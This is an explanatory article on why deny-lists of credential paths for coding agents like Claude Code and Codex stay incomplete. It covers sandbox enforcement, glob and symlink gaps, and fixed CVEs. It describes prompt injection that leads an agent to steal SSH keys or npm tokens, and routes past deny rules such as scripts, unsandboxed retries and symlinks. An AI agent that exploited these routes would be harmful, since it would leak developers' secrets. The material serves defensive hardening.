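# Why deny-lists of sensitive paths for coding agents stay incomplete

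## What a deny-list of sensitive paths is, and the default it corrects

A deny-list of sensitive paths is a list of files and folders that a coding agent's commands may not read. Every path not on the list stays readable. Developers write these lists to protect passwords, private keys and access tokens, because the best-known agents can read most of the disk by default.

### What a coding agent does on a developer's machine

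A command-line coding agent is a program that runs in a terminal and connects a developer to a language model. The developer types a request, such as to fix a failing test, and the model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers, returns a shell command. The program runs that command on the developer's machine and sends the output back to the model, which generates the next command. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way. One request can lead to a long series of commands that list folders, open files, install packages and run tests.

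The agent's commands run with the developer's own file permissions. Operating systems mostly attach permissions to user accounts, not to programs, so a program that a user starts can normally open whatever that user can open. The private SSH key that logs a developer in to servers is typically readable only from the developer's account, so a command from the agent can read it as easily as a command the developer types. David Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (2026) that Codex runs by default "with the permissions of a real user" and can do everything that user can do.

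One safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before it acts. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs tests, but it runs a built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls` and `cat`, without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic responded with a sandbox, which it says cut prompts by 84% in its internal use.

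A sandbox, in this setting, is a boundary that the operating system enforces around the commands an agent runs and the processes they start. If the agent starts a test runner and the test runner starts a Python script, the script runs under the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives git, package managers and test runners as examples of tools that inherit the boundary. A written instruction to the model ("do not open `~/.ssh`") is much weaker, because the model may not follow it and the instruction does not constrain scripts that the model starts.

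### What Claude Code and Codex leave readable

Default read access is what a sandboxed command can read before the user adds any rule. In its October 2026 documentation, Anthropic describes Claude Code's default as "read access to the entire computer, except certain denied directories", and warns that this leaves credential files readable. A credential file holds a password, key or token that grants access to a service. Claude Code has "no built-in credential deny list", so only the files and variables that the user names become off limits.

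Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it is not available on native Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. In each of these cases, the user's sandbox rules have no effect.

Codex has its sandbox on by default, but reading is just as open. Wiesen describes a default mode that can read files "almost anywhere", write only inside the workspace (the folder where the developer started Codex) and reach no internet address unless the user allows it. The April 2026 version of OpenAI's *codex-core*, the README for the program's central component, confirms that the older read-only and workspace-write policies "imply full filesystem read access". In September 2026, OpenAI still listed workspace-write as the sandbox behind the default mode. OpenAI's description there mentions reading and editing files "in the current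 workspace", which a user could easily take for a limit on reading, but neither Wiesen nor the README describes such a limit for that mode.

The one partial exception is Codex on Windows, which can run commands under separate user accounts that need explicit permission to read the developer's files. A code change from February 2026, OpenAI's *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*, withholds that permission for ten folders in the user's profile: `.ssh`, `.gnupg`, `.aws`, `.azure`, `.kube`, `.docker`, `.config`, `.npm`, `.pki` and `.terraform.d`. The effect is a small built-in deny-list, though the stated reason was compatibility: OpenSSH, the standard SSH program, reports a problem when other accounts can read a user's keys.

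Vendors restrict writing much more tightly than reading, mostly because developers' tools need to read so widely. A build may read compilers, shared libraries, language runtimes and settings from all over the disk, and it is hard to list those places in advance. Wiesen gives much the same reason for rejecting AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for applications that "know, up front, exactly what they need to access". Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs the task calls for. Writing is easier to confine because most of what a coding task has to change is in the project folder.

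### Two kinds of list

A deny-list names the paths that commands may not read and leaves all others open, whereas an allow-list names the only paths they may read and the operating system blocks the rest. By default, both agents restrict writing to an allow-list of the workspace, temporary folders and any paths the user adds, but they let commands read the whole disk except for paths the user puts on a deny-list.

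A deny-list and an allow-list can give identical results on paths that the author thought of, but they differ on paths that nobody thought of. Suppose a developer installs a new deployment tool that saves its login token in a hidden folder, and no rule mentions that folder. Under a deny-list, the agent's commands can read the token, and no error message appears. Under an allow-list, the operating system refuses the read. The drawback of an allow-list is that it also blocks harmless files that nobody listed. A build may break until someone adds the missing path, which is annoying but makes the omission visible to the developer.

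Codex users can write either a deny-list or an allow-list. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a sample profile that denies access to the whole disk, then reopens the workspace and a minimal set of folders that common tools need. Claude Code has a comparable setting that blocks reads of the home directory outside the working folders. Users have to opt in to both, and a deny-list is still a smaller change to a working setup.

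### A six-entry example

In practice, a deny-list is a few lines in a settings file. The developer Max Kryvych gives this one for Claude Code's sandbox in *AI Coding Agent Security*, a guide with settings to copy and paste. The tilde stands for the user's home directory.

| Entry | What it usually holds |
|---|---|
| `~/.aws/credentials` | access keys for Amazon's cloud services |
| `~/.ssh/id_*` | private SSH keys under their customary names |
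| `~/.gnupg/` | keys for signing and encrypting with GnuPG |
| `~/.kube/config` | logins for Kubernetes clusters, which run server software |
| `~/.docker/config.json` | logins for registries of container images |
| `~/.npmrc` | settings for the JavaScript package manager npm, often with an access token |

Four of the entries each name a single file, and one names a whole folder. The entry `~/.ssh/id_*` is a glob pattern, a path with a wildcard that can match many files. OpenAI recommends exact paths for stable locations such as `~/.ssh`, and glob patterns for groups of similar files whose locations vary between repositories.

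It is a sensible list. All six places are well known, and a developer who works with cloud services will probably have several of them. But the same guide also contains a longer reference list of home-directory paths that agents should never read, with thirteen entries, and the six do not match it. They cover the GnuPG, Docker and npm entries in full. For Amazon, SSH and Kubernetes the longer list names the whole folder, where the six name one file or one pattern inside it. Seven entries are missing from the six altogether:

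- `~/.azure/`
- `~/.config/gcloud/`
- `~/.config/gh/`
- `~/.pypirc`
- `~/.netrc`
- `~/.terraform.d/`
- `~/.vault-token`

Kryvych offers the longer list as material for readers to build their own, so the difference between his lists is hardly an error. But a reader who only pastes the settings gets just the six entries. OpenAI's ten Windows folders overlap with both lists but match neither. They include `.azure` and `.terraform.d`, but not the file `.npmrc`.

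Adding a credential file to the list also blocks legitimate tools that need it. Anthropic notes that a deny rule for `~/.ssh` hides the key files from git, which can then fail to connect over SSH from inside the sandbox. A developer who runs into this will be tempted to delete the entry.

### Coverage

How good is a given list? Let S be the set of files on one machine that hold live secrets, meaning credentials that the service still accepts. Let D be the set of files that the list actually blocks on that machine. The exposed remainder is S minus D, the files that hold a live secret and that the list does not block. Coverage is the share of S that the list does block:

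coverage = |S ∩ D| / |S|

where the bars stand for the number of files in a set.

A hypothetical developer has live secrets in five files: `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, `~/.npmrc`, `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` (where GitHub's command-line tool can keep its token) and `~/.vault-token` (a login for the password store Vault). The six-entry list blocks the first three, so it covers 60% of the secret files and leaves the GitHub and Vault tokens exposed. For a colleague who has only the first three files, the same list covers 100%. The Kubernetes entry does nothing for either developer because neither has that file. Coverage therefore depends on both the list and the machine, and the number of entries is a poor guide to it.

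The list's author knows D but not S. D follows from the entries, which the author wrote and can test. S depends on which tools the developer has installed, where each tool saves its login, and what copies it has left behind. Signing in to a new tool can enlarge S within a minute. When a service revokes a key, the file that holds it drops out of S even though nothing on the disk has changed. A vendor or blogger who writes a list for strangers has seen none of their machines. A developer who writes one for a single laptop knows more, but still relies largely on memory of every login made on it, including the agent's own, which is easy to forget. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that a malicious project running with full access inside a development container can steal anything available there, "including Codex credentials".

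The deny-list blocks only file reads, and only those made by sandboxed commands. Many developers also keep secrets in environment variables, named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts, and blocking a path does not remove those. Claude Code's built-in Read tool opens files without a shell command and runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's deny-list does not stop it. Separate permission rules govern that tool. The University of Vermont also distinguishes the Read tool from sandboxed commands in its guidance for users.

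### What a list is meant to stop

The mildest threat is an agent reading a secret by mistake. An agent debugging a failed deployment may open a credential file because it appears in the error message, and the command's output then carries the key to the model's servers. A short deny-list of well-known locations works fairly well against such mistakes, since they tend to involve files in the usual places.

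Prompt injection is more serious. An attacker plants an instruction in text that the agent will read, such as a README file, a bug report or a web page, and the model follows it as if the developer had typed it. SSH keys are Anthropic's standard example of what a hijacked agent might steal. Kryvych reports that one such attack, on the coding extension Cline, stole npm tokens.

A malicious package can do harm without tricking the model, because installing it can run a script its author supplied, with whatever read access the agent's command had. Arrange Act Assert, a developer's blog, gives this as the main reason to restrict reads in Claude Code, since a process that can read credentials and reach the network can do damage without write access.

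Network restrictions are a second barrier, because a stolen key is of little use to an attacker until it leaves the machine. Both sandboxes restrict network access by default, but developers loosen the restrictions to get work done. Kryvych's published settings, which include the six entries, also allow connections to github.com, and Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can create ways to take data out.

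Against an attacker, partial coverage protects less than the percentage suggests. A script that searches the whole home directory finds the files missing from the list, and one working credential may be all the attacker needs. If a machine has twenty files with live secrets and a list has an independent 95% chance of blocking each one, the chance that it blocks all twenty is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Real omissions are not independent, so the figure is only a rough illustration, but more secrets do mean more chances to miss one. Secrets also differ in value, so an incomplete list can still limit the damage if its author guessed correctly which files matter most. Blocking the key to a company's production servers is useful even if the list misses a token that can only download packages.

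## How a listed path becomes a block

An entry in a deny-list takes effect only after the agent program turns it into a rule that the operating system applies. The program expands the entry into a full path, combines it with entries from other settings files, and then converts the result into a form the platform's sandbox accepts. An entry can drop out at any of these steps, often without an error message, so the set D in the coverage formula (the files a list actually blocks) depends on all of them.

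### From an entry to a full path

On a Linux laptop where the developer's home directory is `/home/ana`, the agent program expands the entry `~/.aws/credentials` to `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`. The program has to do this itself because the operating system's file functions, unlike shells, don't expand the tilde. This step rarely goes wrong. On a Mac, the same entry would become `/Users/ana/.aws/credentials`.

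Relative paths are riskier because they need a starting folder, and in Claude Code that folder depends on which settings file holds the entry. In Anthropic's example, a single dot means the project folder in a project's settings file but `~/.claude` in the user's settings. If a developer blocks the home directory, uses a dot to allow access to the project again, and then moves both lines to the user settings, the project becomes unreadable, which is easy to notice. By the same logic, a rule that denies `./secrets` would, once moved, apply to a folder inside `~/.claude` that probably does not exist. The project's real `secrets` folder would then be readable, with no obvious sign of a problem.

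Claude Code also has two notations for absolute paths. In the sandbox settings, an absolute path starts with one slash, as in `/tmp/build`. In the permission rules for the built-in file tools, it starts with two, and a single slash means "relative to the project". If Ana copies `/home/ana/.aws/credentials` unchanged from her sandbox settings into a Read rule, the rule covers `home/ana/.aws/credentials` inside her project instead of her real credentials file.

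Codex accepts absolute paths, paths that start with `~`, and keywords such as `:workspace_roots`, which stands for the project folders in use. Paths nested under that keyword must stay inside those folders, and OpenAI notes that Codex rejects an entry such as `../other-repo`.

### Merging settings and settling overlaps

A Claude Code session can load settings from the user, the project, an administrator and the command line. When several of these sources set the same path list, Claude Code merges their entries, so a company's denials and a developer's own denials both apply. A developer can also start a session without one of these sources, in which case Claude Code ignores that source's Read deny rules and its entries in `denyRead`, the sandbox setting that lists unreadable paths.

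The exception is Claude Code's separate `credentials` block for listing secret files. A deny entry there has the same effect as `denyRead`, but Claude Code still applies it when the session leaves out the user's settings. Whether a path stays blocked in such a session can therefore depend on which of the two settings Ana chose.

In Codex, one forgotten configuration line can disable an entire deny-list. Codex's deny entries belong to permission profiles, which do not combine with its older sandbox settings. If any loaded configuration file contains the older `sandbox_mode` line, or the user passes `--sandbox` at startup, Codex replaces the profile with the older settings, which leave the whole disk readable. Administrators can prevent this with a managed list of permitted profiles, which makes Codex use profiles.

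When rules overlap, both programs follow the one with the narrower path, so a developer can deny `~/Documents` and reopen `~/Documents/codex`. When two Codex entries name the same path, a denial overrides permission to read or write. The narrower-path rule can also weaken a deny-list, because an `allowRead` entry for `~/.ssh/config` reopens that file inside a denied `~/.ssh`. Claude Code merges `allowRead` lists too, so the exception may come from a different settings file than the denial. Administrators can make Claude Code honor only their own `allowRead` entries.

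Published guidance conflicts on what happens when allowed and denied paths overlap. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, updated in August 2026, states that `allowRead` overrides `denyRead`, without mentioning which path is narrower. Anthropic's October documentation says the narrower path takes precedence, whether it is allowed or denied. If the university is right, a broad permission to read the home directory would cancel every denial inside it. Anthropic's text is the better guide because it is newer and comes from the vendor, but a developer who relies on overlapping rules should test them on the installed version.

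### What happens when a process opens a file

To read a file, a program must first have the operating system's kernel open its path. The kernel finds the file, checks whether the program may read it, and either grants access or returns an error. Sandboxes intervene at this point, so their rules apply equally to `cat`, a Python script and a compiled test runner. The way the kernel refuses access differs considerably between platforms.

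On macOS, both agents use Seatbelt, the built-in sandbox framework. The agent program starts each command with a profile, a set of rules about what the process may do. When the process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the path with those rules. A rule can cover one exact path, a folder and everything under it, or every path that matches a regular expression (a text pattern). If Ana's command tries to open her AWS credentials, the path matches a deny rule and the open fails. The file does not have to exist when the command starts, because the kernel checks the path when the process tries to open it.

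Linux has no exact counterpart that an ordinary user can switch on, so both agents rely on bubblewrap, a small program that gives a command its own private view of the file system. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, the April 2026 README for the Linux part of Codex, describes how Codex maps the whole disk into the view as read-only, adds the writable project folders on top, and then covers the denied paths with masking mounts. A masking mount is an empty file or directory placed over a path so that a sandboxed process cannot see the original contents. The real file stays where it was, and Ana's other programs can still open it.

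When a process under bubblewrap opens `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`, the kernel follows the path as usual and reaches the mask. Nothing compares the path with a deny-list at that point. Depending on how the agent program built the mask, the process gets a permission error or an empty file. An empty file can mislead both the model and the developer, because the blocked credential file looks like one that nobody has filled in.

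A later mount can cover an earlier one, so their order matters. Codex applies mounts from the broadest path to the most specific. In OpenAI's example, `/repo` is writable, `/repo/a` is denied, and `/repo/a/b` is writable again. If Codex applied the denial last, the denial would hide `/repo/a/b` too.

A mount also needs an existing target, which is a problem when a protected path does not exist yet. To block writes to a missing file, Claude Code creates an empty read-only placeholder at that path while the command runs and removes it afterward. If the session is killed before the cleanup, the placeholder remains and can stop Claude Code from saving its own settings. For protected paths inside writable folders, Codex mounts the null device, `/dev/null`, over the first missing part of the path.

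Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that lets a process restrict itself, instead works from a list of allowed folders. The process declares which kinds of access Landlock should control, such as reading files, and Landlock then forbids them everywhere except in folders the process has granted access to. Each grant covers a whole folder, including its subfolders, and a basic Landlock rule cannot exclude anything inside it.

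A sandbox that can only grant access has no simple way to express "everything except `~/.aws`". A grant on `/home/ana` would include the AWS folder, so the sandbox must instead grant every other item in `/home/ana`, `/home` and `/` separately. If Ana's home directory has 80 items, it alone takes 79 grants. A folder that she creates there after the sandbox starts has no grant, so the command cannot read it. The deny-list has become an allow-list for the directories that lead to `~/.aws`, and a build can fail if it needs an item in them that was not granted.

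Codex avoids this rewriting. It uses Landlock as a fallback only for policies that its older sandbox modes could also express. Those modes allow reading everywhere, so a policy with a read denial stays on bubblewrap. Some Linux machines, particularly restricted containers, cannot run the strongest form of the sandbox. OpenAI writes that Codex refuses policies it cannot support on those machines, and describes the same behavior on macOS.

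On native Windows, Codex uses file permissions to block paths. Windows stores an access list with each file and folder, naming the accounts that may or may not use it, and checks that list whenever a program opens the file. In its stronger mode, which OpenAI calls `elevated`, Codex can run commands under separate accounts, so Windows can deny those accounts a read without affecting the developer's own programs. The weaker `unelevated` mode cannot enforce every combination of permitted and denied paths, and Codex rejects those it cannot enforce.

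A Windows denial also stays in the file's access list until a program removes it, whereas a Seatbelt profile or a private mount view disappears with its process.

### When a pattern meets the disk

Glob patterns such as `**/*.env` take more work to enforce than exact paths. Developers store a project's settings in `.env` files, often including passwords and tokens, and a large repository may have one in each service. On macOS, Codex converts the glob into a regular expression for the Seatbelt sandbox, and the kernel checks that expression whenever a process opens a file.

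Bubblewrap cannot apply a pattern directly, because each mount covers one actual path. Codex therefore searches the project for matching files before it launches the sandbox, then masks each one. It normally uses the search tool ripgrep, with options to include hidden files and files that git ignores. These options matter because ripgrep skips such files by default, and `.env` files are usually both hidden and ignored. If ripgrep is not installed, Codex uses its own search routine. If ripgrep fails for any other reason, Codex abandons the launch and the developer sees an error.

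On Linux, WSL (the Linux environment inside Windows) and native Windows, the pattern protects only the files that matched when Codex ran the search. The developer can limit the search depth with a setting called `glob_scan_max_depth`. OpenAI recommends setting it for patterns that begin with `**`, because deeper searches delay startup. For example, if every folder in a project contained ten more, a search three levels deep would visit 111 folders, and a search five levels deep would visit 11,111.

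Suppose Ana denies `**/*.env` in her project and sets the depth to 3. Assume level 1 means files directly in the project folder, which fits the patterns OpenAI suggests for developers who prefer to write out each level: `*.env`, `*/*.env` and `*/*/*.env`. The same rule then gives different results on her Linux laptop and on a Mac.

| File | Situation | Linux, depth 3 | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.env` | exists before the command starts | blocked | blocked |
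| `services/api/.env` | exists, at level 3 | blocked | blocked |
| `services/api/deploy/.env` | exists, at level 4 | readable | blocked |
| `web/.env` | appears while the command is running | readable by that command | blocked |

On Linux, the third file is readable while the limit is 3. Raising the limit to 4 would cover that file, but not a `.env` file one level further down. A reader can't see this gap from the rule alone, because the pattern appears to cover every depth.

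The fourth file, `web/.env`, appears while a command is already running. On Linux, Codex runs shell commands through bubblewrap one at a time, so the search before the next command should find the file and mask it. The delay hardly matters for a test that takes ten seconds. But an agent may also leave a development server running all afternoon, and that server keeps the view of the disk it started with, without the new mask. This is more worrying when the file comes from outside the sandbox, for example when Ana downloads fresh production settings in another terminal window, because a sandboxed command that created the file itself would mostly have had the contents already.

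Native Windows has the same gap for a different reason. A new file normally inherits its permissions from its folder. If Codex has denied access to each existing `.env` file individually, a new `.env` file in the same folder does not inherit that denial.

Entries that name a folder protect files created later more reliably than patterns do. If `~/.aws` exists when the command starts, a mask over it also hides any file that appears inside it later. On Windows, new files can inherit a denial from their folder. It is therefore better to list the whole folder whenever its location is known, as OpenAI recommends for `~/.ssh`. `.env` files scattered among source code have no such folder, and neither platform blocks a file like `.env.local` if the pattern doesn't match it.

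The same constraint applies to Claude Code on Linux because it also uses bubblewrap. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a developer edits the path lists during a session, the new rules take effect with the next sandboxed command. A new denial does not apply to a command that is already running.

### A wildcard rule that did nothing

In 2026 a developer found that Claude Code's Linux sandbox did not enforce some wildcard deny rules. Under certain conditions, shell commands could read files those rules covered, according to impactaky's *A Deny Read Bug in Claude Code's Bubblewrap Sandbox*. The developer reported the problem to Anthropic, and version 2.1.40 contains the fix.

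The post reproduces an example from Anthropic's own documentation with five ordinary deny rules. Two of them, `Read(./.env.*)` and `Read(./secrets/**)`, contain wildcards. The other three, including `Read(./.env)`, name exact paths.

Claude Code masked each path that should be unreadable by mounting `/dev/null` over it, but its code did not handle paths with wildcards correctly. A project may contain `.env.local` and `.env.production`, but it is unlikely to contain a file literally named `.env.*`. The program therefore has to find the files that match a pattern before it can mask them.

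A casual test could easily have missed the defect, because Claude Code's Read tool checks the permission rules inside the program and does not depend on bubblewrap. A user who asked Claude to open `.env.local` with that tool would have seen a refusal and might have concluded that the rule worked, even though a shell command could still read the file.

The person who found the bug gave this account, without specifying the "certain conditions" or estimating how many users were affected. The explanation is still plausible, and it describes a concrete case of a deny-list that contained the right entries but covered less than its author thought. Codex abandons the launch when its search fails, as a precaution against the same kind of silent omission. OpenAI's developers also added tests that run shell commands under a `**/*.env` denial and check that the secret does not reach the model.

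### Which programs the block applies to

Even a correctly translated rule applies only to processes inside the sandbox. The University of Vermont says the most common mistake is believing that Claude Code's sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

Like the built-in Read tool, hooks and local MCP servers are outside the sandbox, and they run with the user's full access. Hooks are scripts that Claude Code starts at set moments, such as after an edit. Local MCP servers are programs that give the model additional tools, such as database queries. If a hook or server opens `~/.aws/credentials` and returns the contents, the sandbox does not stop it. Codex has a similar boundary, since OpenAI lists MCP servers and app connectors among the components with their own controls.

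When Claude Code's sandbox is on, the program adds the paths from Read deny rules to the sandbox's own denials. A Read deny rule therefore applies to both the Read tool and sandboxed commands, if its slashes are correct. An entry that appears only under `denyRead` applies just to the commands.

An exercise in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) shows the difference without risking a real secret. The reader puts a canary, a made-up value that is easy to search for, into a `.env` file in a practice folder, then adds `Read(./.env)` to the deny list and starts a session in Manual mode with the sandbox off.

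1. Ask Claude to open the file with its Read tool. Claude Code refuses. It also refuses `cat .env`, because it recognizes `cat` as a command that reads files.
2. Ask Claude to run a short script that opens the file and prints it. Claude Code asks for approval, but the prompt shows the name of a script and gives no sign of a file read. If the reader approves, the canary appears in the output. It is also in the session transcript, which Claude Code keeps on disk as plain text.
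3. Turn the sandbox on and run the same script again. The script can no longer open the file, although the reader has not changed the rule.

In the second step, Claude Code could check only the text of the command, which did not mention `.env`. In the third, the operating system blocked the attempt to open the file, so the wording of the command no longer mattered. Soldani presents these as expected results in a worked solution and reports no series of trials, but they agree with Anthropic's description of the two layers. The exercise would probably also have exposed the wildcard defect if the reader had used a wildcard rule and run the script with the sandbox on.

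Soldani then identifies processes that could still read the file with both controls in place, including hooks, local MCP servers, most commands that the developer types in the session, and unsandboxed retries. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may run it again outside, where `denyRead` does not apply. In Manual mode, the developer has to approve the retry. In auto mode, which Soldani gives as the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a second model reviews the command instead. If the developer has already allowed that type of command with a permission rule, the retry runs without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off these retries.

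Developers also deliberately take some commands out of the sandbox. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and on macOS tools such as `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` may fail to verify secure connections there. Anthropic suggests excluding these tools by name. They then run with the user's full access and their own stored credentials. An exclusion is reasonable for a tool that needs its own login anyway, but it lifts every file restriction for that command, including those on unrelated secrets.

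Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, tried to count such gaps in one real setup, a coding agent working on scientific software. He listed fifteen ways the contents of a protected file could reach the agent and checked each against the permission rules and the sandbox. The sandbox covered nine and the permission rules covered three, with two covered by both. Together they covered ten and missed five. Roy based most of these results on documentation and shell behavior, with few direct tests, and each route stands for a class of reads. The counts support using both controls, but they do not measure how often a secret would leak.

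To cover the programs outside the sandbox, Anthropic suggests running Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. That boundary then contains the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers as well as the shell commands.

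## One file under several names: symbolic links, hard links and mounts

A deny rule names a path, but the secret is in a file, and one file can have several paths. A rule may block the path its author had in mind and leave another path to the same file open. A file therefore belongs to D, the set of files a list actually blocks, only if the rules block every path to it.

### How a path leads to a file

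On Linux and macOS, a folder is essentially a table of names. Each name points to an inode, which records where the file's data is on the disk, along with metadata such as its owner, permissions and size. The file's name is stored only in the folder, not in the inode.

A symbolic link is a small file that redirects to another path. A hard link is a second name for the same inode, equal in standing to the first. Suppose Ana has one of each on her Linux laptop:

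```
/home/ana/
    .aws                         symbolic link to dotfiles/aws
    dotfiles/aws/credentials     inode 7781
    old-laptop/aws-keys          inode 7781
```

Three paths now lead to the same access key: `.aws/credentials`, `dotfiles/aws/credentials` and `old-laptop/aws-keys`. When a command opens the first of them, the kernel works through the path one name at a time, as the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* describes:

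1. The kernel starts at the root folder, looks up `home`, and then looks up `ana` inside it.
2. It looks up `.aws` and finds a symbolic link that contains the text `dotfiles/aws`. Because that text has no leading slash, the kernel continues from the folder that holds the link.
3. It looks up `dotfiles` and then `aws`, and arrives at `/home/ana/dotfiles/aws`.
4. It looks up `credentials` there and reaches inode 7781.

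The command gets the file and normally gets no indication that a symbolic link was followed. Linux follows at most 40 symbolic links in one path, so a loop of links causes an error. Resolving a path means replacing every symbolic link in it with its target, which here gives `/home/ana/dotfiles/aws/credentials`.

### What each enforcer compares

The simplest check compares a rule with the path as the agent wrote it, so it doesn't detect where a link leads. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, a request is for `exports/latest` inside a permitted folder, `/repo`, but that path is a link to `/private/payroll`. The slides recommend resolving the path first and then testing whether the result is still inside `/repo`.

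The macOS kernel follows symbolic links before it checks the sandbox rules, so Seatbelt compares each rule with the resolved path. If the path in a rule contains a symbolic link, it does not match the resolved path.

Codex once had this problem with a write permission. Tools for the Go programming language tried to save temporary files in a folder under `/var` that Codex had made writable. On macOS, `/var` is a symbolic link to `/private/var`. The kernel gave Seatbelt the `/private/var` path, which the profile didn't permit, so the write failed. The code change *fix: canonicalize the writeable paths used in seatbelt policy* solved this by resolving each writable folder's path before Codex adds it to the profile.

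A developer noticed that mismatch because a legitimate command stopped working. With the same mismatch in a deny rule, Seatbelt finds no matching denial and the read succeeds without an error. Links are therefore a bigger danger to a deny-list than to an allow-list.

On Linux, a masking mount covers one place in the folder tree. The kernel follows symbolic links before it reaches that place, so if `.aws` is a link to `dotfiles/aws`, a mask over `dotfiles/aws` also hides the credentials from commands that go through `.aws`. Windows file permissions and SELinux labels belong to the file itself, so they apply whichever path a program uses.

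### When `~/.aws` is a link

Links like Ana's are common because of dotfiles repositories. Many programs keep their settings in files whose names start with a dot. A developer who wants the same settings on every machine moves those files into one git repository and puts symbolic links where the programs expect them. The folder `~/.aws` holds harmless preferences, such as a default region, alongside the `credentials` file. A developer who links the whole folder therefore moves the keys into the repository's folder too, even if git ignores them.

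Ana can write her deny rule for the link, `~/.aws`, or for the real folder, `~/dotfiles/aws`. What each rule blocks depends on how the agent program compares it with the requested path. The table covers the case where the program does not resolve symbolic links in the rule's own path.

| Enforcer compares the rule with | Rule names | Read through `~/.aws` | Read through `~/dotfiles/aws` |
|---|---|---|---|
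| path as typed | link | blocked | readable |
| path as typed | real folder | readable | blocked |
| resolved path | link | readable | readable |
| resolved path | real folder | blocked | blocked |
| both paths | link | blocked | readable |
| both paths | real folder | blocked | blocked |

The worst case is an enforcer that compares only the resolved path when the rule names the link. Ana has listed `~/.aws`, which every published list includes, but the rule blocks nothing. A rule for the real folder works much better, but no published list can include it because only Ana knows where she keeps her dotfiles.

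The design of one small open-source agent appears to have this weakness. bug-ops' *File Read Sandbox* states that the agent matches every pattern against the fully resolved path, "so symlink traversal cannot bypass the sandbox". This is true for a link that points into a denied folder. But one of the sample patterns is `/home/*/.ssh/*`, and if `.ssh` is itself a link into a dotfiles repository, the resolved path no longer contains `.ssh`. The agent can then read the keys unless it also resolves its patterns.

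The safest approach is to resolve the rule as well and deny both locations. Claude Code's sandbox does this on macOS. According to Anthropic, when a denied path passes through a link, such as a `~/.claude` folder that links into a dotfiles repository, the sandbox also denies the path's real location. For the user's own rules, this applies to literal `denyRead` and `denyWrite` entries. It isn't guaranteed for entries with wildcards, so Ana would do better to list the folder by name.

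For its built-in file tools, Claude Code checks permission rules against both the requested path and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. In Anthropic's example, a user allows reading in a project and denies access to `~/.ssh`, but the project contains a link named `key` that points to a private SSH key. Claude Code refuses to read the link because the real file fails the allow rule and matches the deny rule. These checks also cover directory junctions, a kind of folder link on Windows.

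On Linux, Codex resolves links when it expands a glob pattern, so if a project's `.env` is a link to a file elsewhere, Codex masks the real file too. Before it builds the mounts, Codex also resolves links in the paths of folders that a command may read or write. OpenAI explains in a later fix that this could make a command fail when the developer had opened the project through a link, because Codex could start the command under the link's name, which did not exist inside the sandbox.

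A path can be resolved only if its target exists, and a link can change after it is resolved. *Canonicalize sandbox paths to prevent symlink bypass*, Feldman's change to the Zed editor, resolves all sandbox paths in advance but silently keeps the original text of additional paths that do not exist yet. With the same fallback, a deny-list rule would still apply to the link's name even after the real folder appeared. And if Ana points `~/.aws` at a different folder while a development server is running, a rule that the agent program resolved at launch still covers the old folder.

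### Defects that vendors have fixed

Claude Code's permission rules have failed on symbolic links more than once. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), an entry in its advisory database, reports that the program did not account for symbolic links when it checked deny rules. If a user had denied Claude Code access to a file, but it had access to a symbolic link to that file, it could read the file through the link. The defect affected all versions before 1.0.120, which contains the fix.

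Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) described almost the same fault in versions before 2.1.7. Neither advisory explains why this case remained after the earlier fix. Both faults match the second row of the table, where the rule names the real location and the request goes through a link.

The opposite direction was addressed later. Before version 2.1.268, Ana's rule for `~/.aws` did not apply when Claude requested `~/dotfiles/aws/credentials` directly. On macOS and Linux, such a rule now also covers the real location if the rule's path starts at the home directory, the disk's root or the settings folder. A user with an older version and a linked folder may therefore have a rule that works in only one direction.

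Ratings of the 2026 defect's severity differ widely. GitLab's entry gives it 7.5 out of 10, while NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database, lists GitHub's rating of 2.3. The two ratings use different versions of the scoring system, and GitLab's is based on a high loss of confidentiality while GitHub's is based on a low one. Either could be right for a given machine, because the damage depends on what the link leads to, such as a production key or a list of editor preferences.

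A link can also cause trouble when two parts of one program treat it differently. In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.64, a sandboxed command could create a link to a place outside the project. Claude Code's own process, which runs outside the sandbox, could then follow that link when writing a file, without asking the user. The Nixpkgs security tracker's *Claude Code* entry notes that neither part could have written there alone. The public record of the flaw dates from April 2026 (NVD, *CVE-2026-39861*, 2026). The flaw concerned writing, but reading is similarly divided between Claude Code's Read tool and its sandboxed commands, so both have to treat links the same way.

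A path can pass a correct check and then lead elsewhere if a symbolic link changes before the file is used. Anthropic's Python SDK includes a memory tool that lets a model keep notes in files. OSV's *CVE-2026-34452* (2026) reports that the asynchronous version of this tool checked that the resolved path was inside the memory folder, but then used the unresolved path for the file operation. A local attacker who could write to the folder might change a symbolic link after the check and before the operation. The defect affected SDK versions from 0.86.0 up to, but not including, 0.87.0. When Claude Code's file tools open an approved file, they now confirm that its path still resolves to the approved location.

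Other software has this problem too. In 2022, researchers at the security company Imperva found that Google Chrome did not properly check where symbolic links led. When a user dragged a folder onto a web page's upload field, links inside it could lead to files elsewhere on the disk that the user had not meant to share (The Hacker News, 2023). INCIBE's *CVE-2022-3656* (2022), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists versions before 107.0.5304.62 as affected, and The Hacker News reports fixes in versions 107 and 108. Computer Weekly's *Chrome vulnerability could have led to widespread data theft* puts the number of people at risk above 2.5 billion, a figure that counts users of the affected browsers rather than victims.

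### Hard links have no original

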